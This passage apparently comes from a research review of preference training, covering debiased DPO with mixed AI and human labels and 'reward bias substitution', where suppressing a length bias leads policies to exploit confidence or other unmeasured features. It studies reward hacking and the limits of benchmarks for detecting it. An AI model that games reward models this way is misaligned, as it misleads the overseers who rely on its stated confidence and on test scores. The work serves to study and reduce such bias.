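The numbers are win rates, against the initial model for reviews and against responses from the dataset for the other tasks. Debiased DPO recovered 29% to 55% of the win rate lost by using mixed labels. Each dialogue result is uncertain by about 2 points, not counting any variation between training runs. When only 5% of the summary pairs had target labels, the method gained 2.4 points according to Haiku and 0.4 according to GPT, which is within the margin of error.

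The "human" labels in these experiments came from models. A sentiment classifier labeled the reviews and Haiku labeled the summaries and dialogue, so a higher Haiku win rate means closer agreement with Haiku, including any bias it has. The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the 20% of target labels, which would show whether adding the AI labels helped. It may not have, because the AI labelers disagreed with the target on a third or more of the pairs, and the simple calculation above suggests that labels with that much disagreement add little or nothing. For image models, Pham and colleagues do report better results than ordinary DPO with the same number of human labels. Their method came close to the results of training on all the human labels while using a quarter of them.

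### When removing one bias strengthens another

Many remedies target a specific feature, such as the length and sycophancy penalties described earlier. These can fail through what Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution", in which suppressing one feature leads the policy to exploit another. For example, their length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate, and made its stated confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

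The formula for several normally distributed features shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.1 per standard deviation to both length and confidence, and β is 0.1. If the two features have a correlation of −0.5 in the reference policy, because longer answers contain more hedging, the bonuses partly cancel and each feature rises by half a standard deviation. Removing the length bonus lets confidence rise by a full standard deviation, even though the confidence bonus hasn't changed. If the correlation were +0.5 instead, removing the length bonus would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 standard deviations to 1.

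The result thus depends on the reference policy, which a fixed benchmark doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. They construct four reference policies for which the reward model, the correction and all the test scores are identical, but the trained policies turn out differently.

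They also reexamined a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter responses on a general benchmark, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Training compares a policy's responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects it.

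None of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward, with at least two reference policies, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that comparing policies trained before and after a correction can distinguish the possible outcomes, but only for features that are measured, so a policy could pass every test and still have moved toward a habit that nobody thought to measure.

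Trusted labels offer some protection against a bias that nobody has identified, because debiased DPO responds to any disagreement between people and the AI. But the feature the AI favors has to appear in the trusted pairs. Suppose it distinguishes the responses in 1% of pairs, and the AI chooses the response with the feature 60% of the time while people choose it 50% of the time. Even if the AI chooses the response with the feature in every disagreement, it takes about 36 such pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors, which requires about 3,600 trusted labels. If the feature becomes common only during training, the original trusted pairs may not contain it.

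Collecting new trusted labels on the trained policy's own responses would help with features that emerge late in training, but not with a bias that people share with the AI labeler. When a shared bias leads both to the same label, the correction is zero.
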